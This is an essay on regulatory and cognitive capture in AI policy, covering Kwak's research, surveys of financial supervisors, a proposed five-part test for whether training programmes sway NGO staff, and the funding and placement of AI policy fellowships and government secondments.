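In August 2008 the economist Willem Buiter told the Federal Reserve's annual conference at Jackson Hole that the Fed was too close to Wall Street, citing a pattern of decisions. During the credit crisis the Fed had begun lending government securities to large dealers, and it let each dealer's own clearing bank value the collateral. Buiter thought this invited dealers to hand over bad assets at high prices. In January 2008 the Fed had also cut its main interest rate by 0.75 percentage points at an unscheduled meeting, and the only explanation he could find in the news was a fall in share prices.

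Buiter thought that Fed officials, without being bribed, were "internalising, as if by osmosis, the objectives, interests and perception of reality" of the industry they supervised.

Buiter also saw the weak point in his argument. Central banks can learn about the economy from falling share prices, so a rate cut that follows them doesn't prove that officials care too much about shareholders. His case rested on his judgement that the cuts were larger than the economy needed. Few participants appeared to agree with him, according to a Wall Street Journal blog quoted in *Fireworks at Jackson Hole* (2008). Three weeks later Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the Fed's fears looked less exaggerated. The collapse didn't justify the arrangement for valuing collateral, but it showed how hard it is to infer capture from a decision alone.

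### Identity, status and relationships

Buiter said little about how the osmosis works. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, described three ways it happens: regulators tend to trust people they see as members of their own group, adopt the views of people with higher status, and avoid upsetting people in their social networks. Kwak calls the result cultural capture because it depends on assumptions that people share but rarely state.

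Kwak's evidence on group identity includes a Swiss army training programme in which officers, assigned to platoons at random, trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. He also describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by staff who were setting up the new US consumer finance agency. A company executive mistook someone from the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors, and the regulator said, "No, I'm one of you."

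AI lobbyists seem to appeal to loyalties other than identification with the industry. Experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) described appeals to party loyalty in the United States and to national pride in Europe, where lobbyists wanted easier rules for local AI companies. None of them suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry.

Status can influence others even when it is unearned. In one experiment, researchers awarded some participants a star, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but effectively at random. In a later bargaining game, others offered the star recipients more money. Bank regulators dealt with people who earned far more than they did and whose theories Nobel prize winners backed. In AI, one interviewee told Wei and colleagues that politicians like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives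 who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as outdated and claim that the people who build AI aren't worried about it.

The press may reinforce cognitive capture. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the New York Times in which 67 per cent of quotations came from technology companies and 6 per cent from civil society. Journalists described industry sources as experts and the others as sceptics. Deferring to the industry can be sensible because its engineers often know more, but it is a mistake to let their knowledge of how a model works determine how much harm the public should accept.

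Relationships matter because people care what their regular contacts think of them. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the productivity of the colleagues working behind her, but only if they often shared shifts. Kwak also quotes a blogger, Steve Randy Waldman, who attended a briefing with senior US Treasury officials. He received only cookies, but left with more sympathy for the officials and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little".

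One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought an executive at a major AI company had more say in policy debates because of a wide circle of friends. Another, an AI ethics researcher, once asked a small group of outspoken critics of corporate influence how many had been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, and a large share had. They were still criticising the industry, so a relationship with a company evidently doesn't always change someone's opinions, or at least not all of them.

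Most of Kwak's experiments involve small sums and low stakes. They show that the three routes exist but not how much they change regulation. Kwak expects them to matter most when an issue is technical, the industry has high prestige and many social ties to its regulators, and it is hard to tell who gains from a policy. AI meets these conditions at least as well as banking did.

### A survey of Dutch supervisors

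Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to measure the identity route directly. They sent an anonymous survey to everyone who supervised financial firms at the Dutch central bank and the country's market-conduct authority, and analysed 254 responses. Respondents had worked in the financial sector for an average of 4.9 years before becoming supervisors.

Six questions measured how strongly respondents identified with the sector. For example, they rated from 1 to 7 whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult, and whether they usually said "we" when talking about it. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers couldn't obtain performance reviews, so they asked respondents how their boss would rate their work.

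Supervisors with longer careers in finance identified with it slightly more (a correlation of 0.17). The link between identification and performance is harder to see. The plain correlation is −0.05, which is practically zero. It becomes −0.17 in a regression that also accounts for other things, chiefly how strongly people identified with their own profession as supervisors. The reason is that people who felt attached to one group tended to feel attached to the other (a correlation of 0.40), and attachment to the profession went with better performance (0.22). For supervisors with the same attachment to their profession, the link between sector identification and performance is therefore

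$$\frac{-0.05 - 0.22 \times 0.40}{1 - 0.40^2} \approx -0.16,$$

which is almost the whole of the published result. Such an adjustment is legitimate, but the finding depends on it. The effect is also small. A supervisor whose identification with the sector is one standard deviation above average would score about 0.12 points lower on the seven-point performance scale.

Among supervisors who identified weakly with their profession, those who felt closer to the financial sector rated their work clearly lower, but this link almost disappeared among supervisors with a strong professional identity. Veltrop and de Haan recommend courses and professional associations for supervisors, which should cost less than keeping them away from bankers. NGOs might protect their technical staff in a similar way by making sure they still spend time with other campaigners.

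The survey can't show that working in finance changed anyone's mind, because the researchers questioned each person only once. It also measured job performance rather than leniency, and a boss who shared the industry's outlook might rate a lenient supervisor highly. Veltrop and de Haan write that time spent at the supervisory agency did not affect identification with the sector, but their regression shows a small positive link (0.14). If that link is real, some of the osmosis Buiter describes may happen on the job.

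Later work focuses more on what industry experience adds. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2022) point out that former bankers may help design better rules and enforce them more effectively, but their ties to old colleagues may lead to favouritism. Nobody seems to have run a survey like the Dutch one of AI policy staff.

### What experts say about capture in AI

The closest evidence for AI comes from Wei and colleagues, who held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society groups. None worked at the time for a company developing general-purpose models. The researchers showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which were most relevant to AI.

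| Route | Interviews in which it came up (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures record what experts perceived, not how often each kind of influence occurs or how well it works. Seeing the table of options may also have made interviewees think of routes they would otherwise have missed. But interviews probably undercount cognitive capture, since people who have absorbed an industry's outlook are unlikely to report it. Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

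Some of the agenda-setting they described would affect an NGO's technical staff in particular. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. An expert at a British think tank worried that a political question that many groups have a stake in could become a "technocratic discipline". This kind of agenda-setting could have led the statistician in the chatbot example to stop contesting the 2 per cent limit without adopting any of the industry's beliefs.

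Since then, Birhane and colleagues have listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common types were attempts to shape public debate and to get around the law. They say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. News articles are a poor source of evidence on cognitive capture, because journalists report lobbying, donations and lawsuits but seldom notice when an official gradually stops asking a question.

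### Learning or capture?

Some of what people learn from working with engineers should change their minds. An advocate who spent six months among people who build AI models and never revised a position would be a poor choice for the job.

The same difficulty arises with Kwak's bank regulators. In the 1990s the main regulator of US national banks classed credit card late fees as interest, which freed banks from most states' limits on those fees. Consumer groups and 25 states opposed the banks in court. The regulator's staff may have identified with the banks, or they may have honestly concluded that a single set of rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that the hard part was telling cultural capture from "plain old ideology". He thinks proof will be impossible in most cases, because people always have several reasons for their beliefs.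 But he argues that ignoring the problem would leave governments with rules against bribery and no protection from subtler influence.

Kwak's chapter appeared in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2013), which defines capture narrowly. The regulated industry must have steered regulation away from the public interest on purpose, and consistently or repeatedly. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say what the public interest was and prove intent. Kwak accepts that cultural capture may not meet this definition, because it often involves no plan and the public interest may be unclear at the time. Carpenter has also warned, as Tran and colleagues note, that a rule can match one group's preferences without that group having captured the regulator.

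Strictness is useful because accusations of capture are easy to make and serve many purposes. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations made by companies. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that the danger of capture by large technology companies is a reason to pass fewer laws about new technology. Within an NGO, a careless accusation would fall mostly on the people who had learned the most.

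### A test with five parts

The strict definition has to be adapted for an NGO that wants to know whether a training programme has changed its staff. Intent can be dropped, since a host may change people's minds without trying to. Five conditions remain:

1. The staff recorded their positions before the programme began. Otherwise, nobody can tell a changed mind from one that always agreed with the host.
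2. The NGO stated in advance what outcome would serve the public, in terms that do not depend on the host's advice.
3. A comparison group of similar people did not take part, because opinions on AI also change with the news.
4. The participants' positions moved towards those of the host or funder by more than the comparison group's did.
5. No new evidence explains the difference.

If all five hold, cognitive capture is a reasonable conclusion. If the fifth fails, the participants have probably learned something.

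Suppose a coalition of consumer groups wants more people who can argue about the chatbot standard, and a developer offers it 12 six-month training places. The coalition has 24 suitable volunteers, so it draws lots. Its benchmark is that a chatbot should give harmful answers to no more than 5 prompts in 1,000. Before the draw, each volunteer writes down the highest failure rate that the standard's test should allow. The average is 0.5 per cent in both groups, and the developer wants 2 per cent. (The coalition, the developer and the figures are all invented.)

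Six months later, the trainees' average is 1.2 per cent and that of the other volunteers is 0.6. The shift associated with the training is

$$(1.2 - 0.5) - (0.6 - 0.5) = 0.6$$

percentage points in the developer's direction. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about $0.5\sqrt{2/12} \approx 0.2$ points. A gap of 0.6 is therefore hard to put down to luck, and the first four conditions hold.

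But the trainees have also learned that the software used to grade the answers wrongly marks 0.5 per cent of harmless answers as harmful. A chatbot that only just met the coalition's benchmark would then have a measured failure rate of

$$0.005 + 0.005 \times 0.995 \approx 0.010,$$

or 1 per cent. Raising the limit to 1 per cent doesn't weaken the benchmark at all. The coalition checks this evidence and gives it to the other 12 volunteers, whose average rises from 0.6 to 1 per cent. That leaves an unexplained gap of 0.2 points, about what chance would produce. The coalition can't say whether the training captured anyone, but it can still reject a limit of 1.2 per cent, which would allow about 7 harmful answers in 1,000.

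If the other volunteers had read the same evidence and stayed at 0.6 per cent, capture would be more likely but still not certain, since the trainees might have seen things in the developer's offices that are hard to put in a document.

The developer also chose what to show the trainees. Suppose the grading software also misses half of the harmful answers, and nobody told them. The chatbot that just meets the benchmark would then score only about 0.75 per cent, and a 1 per cent limit would be too lax. The trainees would have been misled even though everything they learned was true. The coalition should therefore have an outsider check what the evidence leaves out. Outsiders can have blind spots too, because people with different politics read different research. Tran and colleagues cite a study of US congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5 per cent of the cited papers were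 cited by both parties' sides.

The test also requires large groups. The coalition would need about 100 people in each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of 0.2 points, and few training programmes are that large. The test cannot be used on a single employee, such as the statistician, but she could write down her view of the 2 per cent limit each year, and two statisticians without ties to the industry could review her reasons for any change. If she argues only about prompts in committee but her written view stays at 0.5 per cent, her choice is tactical, as it seems to have been for the human-rights advocates at the IETF.

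The test also doesn't detect influence through selection. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their view. Those people then get more money and attention, though nobody's opinion has changed. To detect this, the coalition would have to compare the initial views of the people a programme accepted with those of the applicants it rejected.

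### When the funder is a foundation

Carpenter and Moss's definition covers only capture by the regulated industry, so it excludes capture by a charitable foundation. Other writers use the idea more widely. Kwak mentions critics who say that environmental groups captured the EPA, and cites a rebuttal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that an AI regulator would also come under pressure from groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry.

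Companies and professions have commercial interests, which make the direction of their influence fairly easy to predict. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees expected AI companies to want weak rules or none, although some thought large companies might welcome rules that match what they already do. A foundation pursues priorities rather than profits, so it is more likely to influence what an NGO works on than how lenient the NGO becomes.

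Suppose a foundation that worries about AI-assisted weapons pays for a consumer group's AI team. Two years later, the team spends 70 per cent of its time on weapons, up from 20 per cent, and members' complaints about automated loan decisions go unanswered. The team may be stricter towards AI companies than before, so a test for leniency alone would not detect the change.

The five conditions still work if the group records different things. It would need to write down how it divides its time before the grant, use its members' own ranking of problems as the benchmark, and compare itself with similar groups that didn't get the grant. New evidence, such as a test in which a released model gave useful help with a weapon, could explain a change in how the group divides its time.

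The group should also ask its staff how they would spend the money if the grant had no conditions. If they would go back to working on loan decisions, they depend on the funder but still have their own priorities, and another source of money could solve the problem. If they would keep working on weapons and can't point to new evidence, they may have adopted the funder's view. Finance Watch's record doesn't show which of these applies to it.

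Kwak's three routes apply to foundations too, because grantmakers have prestige and meet the people they fund. He cites an experiment in which low-status participants tended to copy the donations of high-status participants who gave first. If smaller foundations follow a prestigious one in the same way, an NGO could have five funders with the same priorities.

There is much less research on influence from outside industry than on influence from industry. Wei and colleagues deliberately limited their study to corporate influence. They note that other special interests can influence policy in different ways, and cite work on the AI safety community as an example. An NGO that accepts a foundation's money and a developer's training would have to run the test twice, once on what its staff work on and once on how strict they are.

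## Fellowships

The volunteers in the last section's example went to a developer to learn. Most American AI fellowships instead place engineers and scientists in the offices of legislators and officials, while someone other than the host office pays their salaries.

Congress takes fellows because it has few technical staff of its own. *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to have a personal staffer who worked only on AI. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) describes how Travis Moore, about ten years earlier, had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill for the congressman he served as legislative director. He found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company. This made him "deeply uncomfortable", and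 he later founded TechCongress, one of the programmes below.

| Programme | Who pays | Where fellows work | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Mostly foundations and donor-advised funds | Congress, federal agencies, think tanks | 6 or 12 months, up to two years |
| AAAS congressional AI cohort | Technology companies (about 35 per cent in 2023), foundations, individuals | Congress | One year |
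| TechCongress | Foundations | Congress | 10 or 12 months |
| R Street course | R Street, a free-market think tank | Congressional staff keep their own jobs | Six evenings |
| Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic | Research projects with Anthropic mentors | Four months |
| Ford-Mozilla Open Web Fellows | Ford Foundation and Mozilla | NGOs | Ten months |

### Who pays

The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the best-known of these programmes. Tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* record $30.1 million in grants to it between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million of that, or 39 per cent. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both pass on money for other donors, so the filings don't show the original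 source of nearly half the total.

This money allows Horizon to pay well by the standards of public service. Its call for 2027, reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), offers $78,000 to junior fellows, $130,000 to fellows and at least $190,000 to senior fellows. With allowances, a mid-level fellow can cost $153,000 a year, about the same as the one evaluation priced earlier, and the host pays none of it.

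The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists in government for 50 years, mostly with money from the federal government, foundations and non-profits. Its AI cohort, by contrast, began with a proposal from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. In July 2023 he suggested a group of AI fellows for Congress over dinner with the head of AAAS, then wrote to friends who ran technology companies. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35 per cent of the money, and six fellows started in Senate offices that October. According to Bordelon, AAAS said the companies could not influence who became a fellow or where fellows worked.

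Even so, the companies' money influenced the topic and timing, since six more AI specialists reached the Senate just as it was considering how to regulate AI. Mundie was open about wanting this, and argued that good policy requires talking to the people "who actually are doing the stuff".

TechCongress takes no money from companies and lets no funder provide more than 25 per cent of its budget, according to TechCongress' *About Us*. It started with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman but now relies on foundations such as Ford and Packard. Ford approved $615,000 in 2023, and Packard gave $450,000 in 2023 and again in 2026 (Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation*). TechCongress pays mid-career fellows $96,750 a year and early-career fellows an annual rate of $73,500, less than Horizon pays.

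The programmes' funding overlaps more than their rules suggest. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists Horizon grants of $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS. Horizon's director described the AAAS grant as leftover general funds. The sums are small, but an office that takes a TechCongress fellow to avoid Horizon's donors is still indirectly linked to them.

### Who gets chosen

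A funder can influence a fellowship programme through the choice of fellows, even if it never speaks to them. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI's long-term risks. However, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for Horizon's first fellows, wrote in a 2022 document that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". The document also welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page omitted the sentence about shared interests.

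Advertising also affects who applies. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The movement's website lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks, which probably attracts more applicants who share that concern. But Horizon also recruits through university careers offices, and its 2027 call for applications doesn't mention catastrophe.

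AAAS chose six AI fellows for 2025–26 from more than 230 candidates, according to Wood (2025). One of them, the cybersecurity researcher Guenevere Chen, said her interviewers included corporate technology chiefs as well as lawyers, scientists and former fellows. The programme invites nominations from industry, according to Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025), and two of its first six fellows had worked for big technology companies. Former employees know how such companies build and test their products, which the hosts do not, but they may also share their old colleagues' idea of what is reasonable.

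TechCongress tries to avoid specialists who want to advance a cause. Moore told Bordelon that it was a "red flag" when an applicant wanted to work only on AI. This reduces the risk of placing an advocate, but it may also turn away people who know the subject best. Nine of the 15 fellows listed in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* still have AI among their topics.

### What fellows learn

Horizon's fellows already know about technology, so their training covers politics. From January to March, they study part-time online, learning how the federal government works and how to write memos and analyse policy. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting dozens of people who work on technology policy. For an engineer with no contacts, that weekend may be the most useful part. Kwak's relationship route would also begin there, because new fellows will want these people to think well of them.

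Some programmes instead teach AI to people who already work in Congress. In 2026, R Street Institute's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* consisted of six two-hour evening sessions. The institute told applicants that they would look at AI "through a market-oriented lens" and discuss "the pitfalls of picking winners and losers". None of the sessions was about testing models. Twelve hours is enough to teach a staffer the vocabulary and one set of arguments, but not enough to teach them to check a developer's claim.

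R Street is at least open about its viewpoint, and congressional staff can balance it with another course, such as Georgetown University's *Congressional Technology & Policy Fellowship*. A founder of the US Digital Service, the government's in-house technology team, designed that fellowship. The greater problem is that R Street's sessions are off the record, so outsiders can't tell whether a speaker misled the staff.

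The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-of-centre think tank, trains conservative staff and co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that takes them to San Francisco to hear from AI companies (Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*). Its AI policy director, Samuel Hammond, says congressional staff often come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Staff who are that new to the subject are likely to be influenced by whoever explains it to them first.

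### The placement

Horizon's fellows decide which offices to approach, and the institute helps with introductions and interview practice. Most receive several offers. Once a fellow starts, the host directs all their work. TechCongress fellows report to a senior staffer in their office, and TechCongress lists writing legislation and preparing hearings and investigations among their duties.

Placing fellows in a host's office does the most to close the technical capacity gap. Moore's successor could now ask a fellow in the same office about a cybersecurity bill. Because the host directs the fellows' work, a funder can't easily tell them what to write.

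Supervision works less well against opinions a fellow already holds. A senior staffer can reject a clause the boss would dislike politically. But if the fellow says that a test detects most dangerous models, and nobody else in the office understands the test, the staffer has to trust the fellow or find another expert. An office with fellows from two programmes would have some protection. In late 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds each had one fellow from Horizon and one from AAAS. However, fellows from the two programmes might agree with each other more than with a consumer group.

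### The dispute over Horizon

In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for all three senators leading on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow came to Congress directly from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for companies developing advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, got most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna and had long worried that future AI systems might threaten human survival.

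Some critics thought the fellows would change what Congress paid attention to. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University thought Congress might act on AI only once before losing interest, so the choice of topic mattered a great deal. A test for leniency towards the industry would miss this kind of influence over priorities.

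Raji and others also saw a commercial interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Licences might protect both companies from smaller rivals. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows.

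Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue policy goals or send fellows to particular offices, and that it included people who disagreed about AI's dangers. He said it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organisation had never played an active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Levine also said that its grant to OpenAI was for safety work and bought no shares, and that licences would cost large developers the most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy.

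The senators' offices mostly said their fellows had less influence than the critics feared. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides. Senator Todd Young's fellow was a biosecurity specialist with little involvement in AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mainly on a semiconductor law. Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

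The commercial objection has since weakened. Congress has not passed a licensing law, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed licences even before the article appeared. By late 2025 the criticism was about export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* used Senator Jim Banks as its main example. Banks hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office had also joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's in writing letters that criticised Nvidia's dealings with China. A programme that served the AI industry would be unlikely to antagonise the industry's main chip supplier.

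The objection about priorities is harder to answer, because many effective altruists support export controls. A Horizon profile described a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee as "supporting export controls". But many Republicans who care about national security also support them, and they chose to hire these fellows. The Examiner had no evidence that Banks's fellow worked on the bill, and Banks's office didn't reply when asked. A source close to Horizon said that some fellows doubted both effective altruism and export controls, and that some had published essays against the movement's warnings about AI.

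Horizon told the newspaper that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that hosts decide what fellows work on. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. These are reasonable safeguards against a funder giving instructions. TechCongress's 25 per cent limit is easier for outsiders to check, and Good Ventures' share of the recorded grants to Horizon would have exceeded it.

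Stretton's rule would solve the conflict of interest, but a foundation usually pays for AI fellows because it cares about AI policy, so applying the rule strictly would keep most such fellows away from the subject they know. Skaggs's demand for disclosure has much smaller drawbacks. Horizon already lists its fellows and their hosts, so the main thing missing is the names of the donors behind the two pass-through funds.

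### Where fellows go next

Horizon says more than 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. TechCongress had placed 130 fellows by the end of 2025, 35 of whom became permanent congressional staff (TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025)). It says over two-thirds stay in the public sector. In 2023, Moore said that about two-thirds of fellows wanted to remain in Congress, but offices could afford to keep just under a third.

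These percentages don't show what the fellowships achieved, because people who apply for a policy fellowship are already interested in policy careers. The People Lab's *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?* accounts for this by comparing fellows with rejected finalists. It tracks more than 2,000 applicants to four American programmes, none of them about AI. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to have a government job. The gap later shrank but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists more often went into universities, consulting, law or other private work.

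If Horizon had an effect of the same size, about 60 per cent of its alumni would have ended up in policy without it. This is only a rough estimate because Horizon also counts jobs in think tanks. Founders Pledge's review for potential donors, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, judged it "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on careers, although every fellow interviewed said Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service.

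A fellow who becomes a permanent staffer leaves the funder's payroll, which ends the conflict of interest that Stretton objects to, but any assumptions the fellow picked up will last longer. Some Horizon alumni also mentor newcomers in its Career Accelerator, a nine-month online programme (La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator* (2026)). The accelerator had 45 participants in its second cohort and aims for 100 to 150 a year, with grants of up to $100,000 each, according to a job advertisement, Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*. A network that grows this way can keep expertise in Washington for decades, but it can also make one group's view of AI seem like the ordinary professional view.

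There is only anecdotal evidence on whether this has happened. The People Lab measured jobs, not opinions or laws. TechCongress credits its fellows with helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies and passing a law on open government data, and the Examiner points to Banks's bill. None of these accounts compares an office that had a fellow with a similar one that didn't. Programmes that turn away hundreds of applicants could run a better study by surveying finalists before the decision and again two years later, in line with the test in the last section.

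Congress could instead employ its own experts. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican who has sponsored bills on AI incidents and shutdown controls, is hiring an AI fellow directly for the Congress that starts in January 2027. Until the 1990s, Congress had its own office for such advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost $22 million a year when it closed. Zwetsloot hopes that fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary.

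### Fellowships at AI companies

AI developers also run research fellowships. Anthropic's began in 2024 and has offered its 2026 fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows spend four months on a safety project under Anthropic researchers and usually publish the result. An NGO's statistician would learn more about testing models there than from congressional briefings.

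However, Anthropic pays, selects and mentors the fellows and suggests their research topics, and more than 40 per cent of the first cohort later joined its staff. A fellow who hopes for a job there has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, even if nobody there would mind. Fellows mainly use public and open-weight models, so they gain skills but learn little about unreleased systems. The NGO in the earlier example would get free training for its statistician but might then lose her to the developer whose chatbot she was supposed to check.

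### What NGOs get

Consumer groups and unions gain little directly from the larger programmes. Horizon places people in government and at think tanks such as Carnegie, RAND and the Heritage Foundation, and junior fellows can go only to think tanks. AAAS's AI cohort and TechCongress serve only Congress. Think tanks count as civil society in a broad sense, but few answer to members as unions do.

Fellowships also benefit civil society indirectly. Moore argues that fellows make Congress a stronger check on special interests, and two of TechCongress's 2026 fellows are working on consumer protection. An NGO that has found a flaw in a proposed test now has someone in those offices who can follow the argument and will notice if the NGO is wrong.

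Some programmes place technical experts inside NGOs. The Ford-Mozilla fellowships, which began in 2015, paid technologists to work at groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Amnesty International. One of the first fellows, the programmer Paola Villarreal, went to the ACLU's Massachusetts branch and analysed data on drug convictions that depended on a state chemist who had falsified tests. In 2017, after years of litigation by the ACLU and others, prosecutors dropped more than 21,000 of these cases. Lawyers did most of the work, so the case is only anecdotal evidence for fellowships. But the ACLU already had a goal and a legal strategy and lacked someone who could handle the data, which is the situation where a fellow should help most.

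Such a placement carries less risk of capture than one at a developer because the NGO chooses the problem. But the fellow leaves after ten months, and a group that couldn't afford a programmer before usually still can't. Mozilla later merged the scheme into a wider set of fellowships. The European AI & Society Fund has paid researchers and investigators to study market power in AI, which gives campaigners evidence but doesn't add anyone to their staff. ARTICLE 19's fellowship trains people for standards bodies.

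The Pathways to Policy Fellowship, which AAAS introduced for 2026–27, may add places for NGOs. It sends scientists to organisations outside government, including think tanks and private companies, so a consumer group that wants a fellow will have to compete with both.

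## Secondments

Most of the fellows in the last section had to find a new job when their placement ended, whereas people on secondment already have one. The Scottish Government defines an inward secondment as a temporary move into a civil service department by someone who "remains an employee of the external organisation". The home employer may keep paying the salary, or the host may refund it. UK departments can fill these posts without the open competition that most civil service jobs require, so they can get a specialist quickly. But a secondee, unlike most fellows, knows which employer will decide on their next promotion, and so may have a reason to favour it.

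Some secondments are called fellowships. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) runs a 2026/27 "fellowship" that is a 12-month part-time secondment into its policy teams. C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) describes another DSIT scheme, which is open only to people who already work for a UK organisation on a contract that outlasts the fellowship. The scheme refunds up to £85,000 a year of their salary. According to the UK government, Meta funded it through a grant to the Alan Turing Institute. The fellows use open-source AI models, and Meta was then a leading publisher of openly downloadable ones. This suggests that a company can have an interest in a secondment scheme even when it doesn't lend staff.

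### Who lends staff to whom

| Direction | Example | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Company to government | Managers in the US Tech Force | One or two years of unpaid leave on a government salary |
| Government to company | The US Defense Department's exchange for cyber and IT staff | Officials work at a company, then return |
| NGO to government | A Tony Blair Institute adviser at DSIT | 11 months, paid for by the institute |
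| Government to government | National experts at the European Commission | The home administration pays the salary and the Commission an allowance |
| NGO to company | METR's investigators at OpenAI (the nearest case) | Six days in total, as an inspection |

Governments host most secondees. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, writes that secondments into government have proliferated and often target academics. Private firms also seconded 119 people to the Scottish Government between August 2010 and July 2017, about 17 a year, but the government did not keep central records of what they did.

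Secondments from government to companies are less common. In June 2026 the US personnel agency said it wanted to send more federal staff to companies, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. An agency official said NASA staff could visit firms such as Boeing, but as far as he knew only for a week or two.

NGOs have fewer ways to arrange secondments. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits, though not from ordinary companies. But an NGO with ten employees still loses a tenth of its workforce when it lends one. Placing someone at an AI developer would be harder because the company would want a confidentiality agreement, so the employee might return well trained but unable to discuss the most useful things she had learned.

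### The US Tech Force

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency, launched the Tech Force in December 2025. Most of its members are early-career engineers who take two-year government jobs, not secondees. OPM wanted 1,000 people in the first cohort. Its director, Scott Kupor, said on 17 November 2026 that about 500 had started work, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026). That is still twice as many as the previous administration's AI hiring drive recruited in a year, by the figures in LawAI's *US Tech Force*.

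Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) reports that the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) was recruiting more than 100 managers as secondees from partner companies, which include Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. The companies can nominate employees, who formally remain company staff. The first manager had started at OPM by June.

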